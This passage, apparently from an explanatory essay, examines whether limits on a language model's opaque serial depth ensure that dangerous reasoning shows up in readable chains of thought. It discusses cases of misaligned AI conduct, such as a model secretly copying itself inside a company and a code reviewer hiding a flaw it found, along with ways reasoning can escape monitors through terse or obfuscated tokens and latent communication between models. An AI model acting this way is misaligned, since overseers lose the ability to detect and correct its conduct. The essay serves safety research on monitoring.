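For Gemma 3 1B this comes to 1,976, close to the detailed count. The logarithms change slowly, so the result depends mostly on the number of layers, and the two are strongly correlated across open-weight models.

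DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an exception. Each of its 61 layers runs two long normalization procedures. Across the model, these add about 12,200 to the depth, and without them the longest path is 25% shorter. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it couldn't carry out any hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues say the high figure reflects a flaw in their definition.

They found that depth has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep scaling models in the same way, depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000.

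Serial depth figures from different counting methods can't be compared directly. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a threshold proposed by Fabien Roger, who counts a model as reasoning mainly in text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses words. Roger puts one forward pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so the threshold would allow about 250 passes without writing any text. The NLS formula gives 8,064 operations for GPT-3, based on its 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and 2,048-token context, so the same threshold would allow only 12 passes. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both with the same method.

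### From long chains to visible plans

The case for relying on written reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues present it, has roughly this form:

1. A long enough chain of dependent operations must pass through written tokens.
2. The most dangerous behavior requires such chains.
3. People can read the tokens.
4. Therefore, someone who reads them can see the dangerous reasoning.

For an ordinary transformer, the first premise follows from the architecture without any conjecture about complexity classes. If a model's opaque depth is at most 11,662, a chain of a million dependent operations has to pass through at least 85 written tokens.

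However, this describes chains that the model runs, and a task may not need a chain that long. Showing that a task forces the model to write out its reasoning would require proving that no circuit of reasonable size solves the task within the model's opaque depth. Nobody can prove this for natural tasks of practical size. With the gates that NLS depth allows, one gate can combine two shuffles of the cups, so a circuit needs a depth of at most 10 to follow 1,024 shuffles. The bound on Gemma 3 1B's opaque depth is almost 200 times that.

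The bound also isn't an estimate of what a model does between tokens. Without written steps, the Qwen3 models that He and colleagues tested almost always failed on lists of four rotations, which need only two rounds of pairing. And unwritten work can increase while the bound stays the same. For example, Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to multiply without written steps and didn't change its architecture. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that this kind of training leaves NLS depth unchanged.

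Astra shows how hard it is to infer a model's abilities from its depth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks without reasoning tokens than earlier models, and cites a UK AI Security Institute evaluation suggesting that its time horizon without them may have grown about tenfold. Yet OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Greater depth could still be part of the explanation. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's other recent models were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra might be two or three times as deep as those models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about 6 and tripling it by about 18, a range that includes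 the tenfold increase. But the estimate comes from open-weight models that differ in more than depth, and looping the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. According to Gizmodo, Korbak, now at OpenAI, instead attributes the decline in how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning to the model's greater intelligence. The public evidence doesn't settle whether he or those who point to the architecture are right.

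### Decisions that need little serial work

The second premise is plausible for elaborate schemes. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a model that secretly sets up an unauthorized copy of itself inside a company. The model would probably have to develop a strategy and revise it when something goes wrong, and each revision depends on the one before.

Other harmful acts are much simpler. Suppose a model reviewing code finds a serious flaw and reports that the code is fine. Finding the flaw may take a lot of reasoning, but an honest review would take the same work. The dishonest part is the final decision to hide the flaw, which could easily fit into a single forward pass. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect more exceptions as people entrust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

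*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) treats this premise as something developers must test. A developer who relies on monitoring would have to measure a model's dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought and show that they aren't enough to cause a catastrophe. Such tests measure ability directly, so developers don't have to infer it from a depth bound. But the tests can underestimate a model's ability if the testers don't find the right way to draw it out.

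OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide essential reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It concludes that the risk of escaping a monitor may be largely limited to tasks that don't need a chain of thought. But OpenAI reports in the same document that the set of such tasks has expanded greatly, so this limit is less reassuring than it would be if the set were small and stable.

### Readable steps and missing steps

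As the tulip-and-granite example showed, a model can depend on its written steps without their words meaning what they seem to mean. The third premise therefore rests on evidence about training and behavior, some of which is encouraging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models could do a task well only by writing out their reasoning, and struggled to do so without a monitor noticing. Sheffield and colleagues mention an experiment by Anthropic that trained a base model either on another model's reasoning or on a paraphrase of it. The results were similar, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the text's ordinary meaning, which paraphrasing preserves.

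Training can weaken this connection even when nobody intends it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* studies models trained against a monitor that sees only their outputs. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. The reward for the output also reinforces such reasoning, because it makes a safe-looking output more likely. In both cases, the reasoning becomes less informative.

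Even clear tokens can leave out relevant reasoning. The chain of a million operations had to pass through at least 85 tokens, but those could be terse notes scattered through 50,000 tokens about something else. Opaque depth also doesn't limit parallel work, so a model could weigh many short considerations at once and write down only one. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures *legibility*, how easily a reader can follow the text, separately from *coverage*, how much of the relevant reasoning the text includes.

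Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a readable node as a snapshot of the computation. If one draft of a diffusion model's text gives the answer as 8 and the next gives it as 7, a reader knows that the model changed its answer but not why. In ordinary chains of thought, the text usually includes the reason, because models learned from people who explained themselves. The depth bound doesn't guarantee that it will. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, the visible reasoning might be harmless while the incriminating reasoning is hidden.

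### What a loose bound can rule out

The bound is much more useful against very long plans. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens and its opaque depth is 10,000. The run can contain a chain of up to 500 million dependent operations, but no more than 10,000 of them can occur in sequence without passing through a written token. A scheme that needed a chain 1% of that length would have to pass through at least 499 tokens. Each token might be cryptic, but a monitor would have many chances to notice something odd. This would hold even if the depth estimate were off by 28%, or by a factor of ten.

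Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute is skeptical of such reassurance. In a comment quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he reports that the circuit complexity experts he asked think a depth bound helps only if it is very low. He calls a bound in the hundreds (presumably of layers, according to the post) "a fake bound". The cups example supports his view, since 80 layers are enough for 262,144 shuffles.

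His objection is weaker for work that nobody knows how to do in parallel. With the best construction described earlier, the same 80 layers can evaluate only 40 levels of a wide circuit. Planning may be work of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis which implies, under widely believed conjectures, that no low-depth circuits can solve the general problem of choosing a series of actions when their outcomes are partly random. But this is again a worst-case result about problems of growing size, and a particular harmful plan might be short, or similar to one in the training data.

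Comparisons between architectures don't depend on any of this. If the agent in the example switched from written tokens to latent thoughts, its longest possible unwritten chain would grow from 10,000 operations to 500 million. A developer could see this before training the model, when its behavior can't yet be tested. Sheffield and colleagues defend NLS depth mainly on these grounds, as a complement to direct tests of what models can do without writing and how well monitors can follow them.

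This use requires developers to report the right depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a coauthor of the NLS paper, points out that a looped model might have a low depth that its developer could easily raise. For example, Geiping and colleagues' looped model could make effective use of 64 loops, although it rarely ran that many in training. Sheffield and colleagues therefore think it is worth knowing both the highest depth used in practice and the highest depth at which a model could readily run. Redwood Research separately proposes that companies include internal prototypes close to the frontier.

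In a September 2026 *Fortune* article, Kahn reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

A limit on opaque depth could be part of such a standard, but it wouldn't cover every change that makes models harder to oversee. If many models that already reason in latent thoughts began exchanging vectors instead of text, their combined opaque computation could grow enormously while its longest serial chain grew much less. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation that a group of models can perform without communicating through readable tokens.
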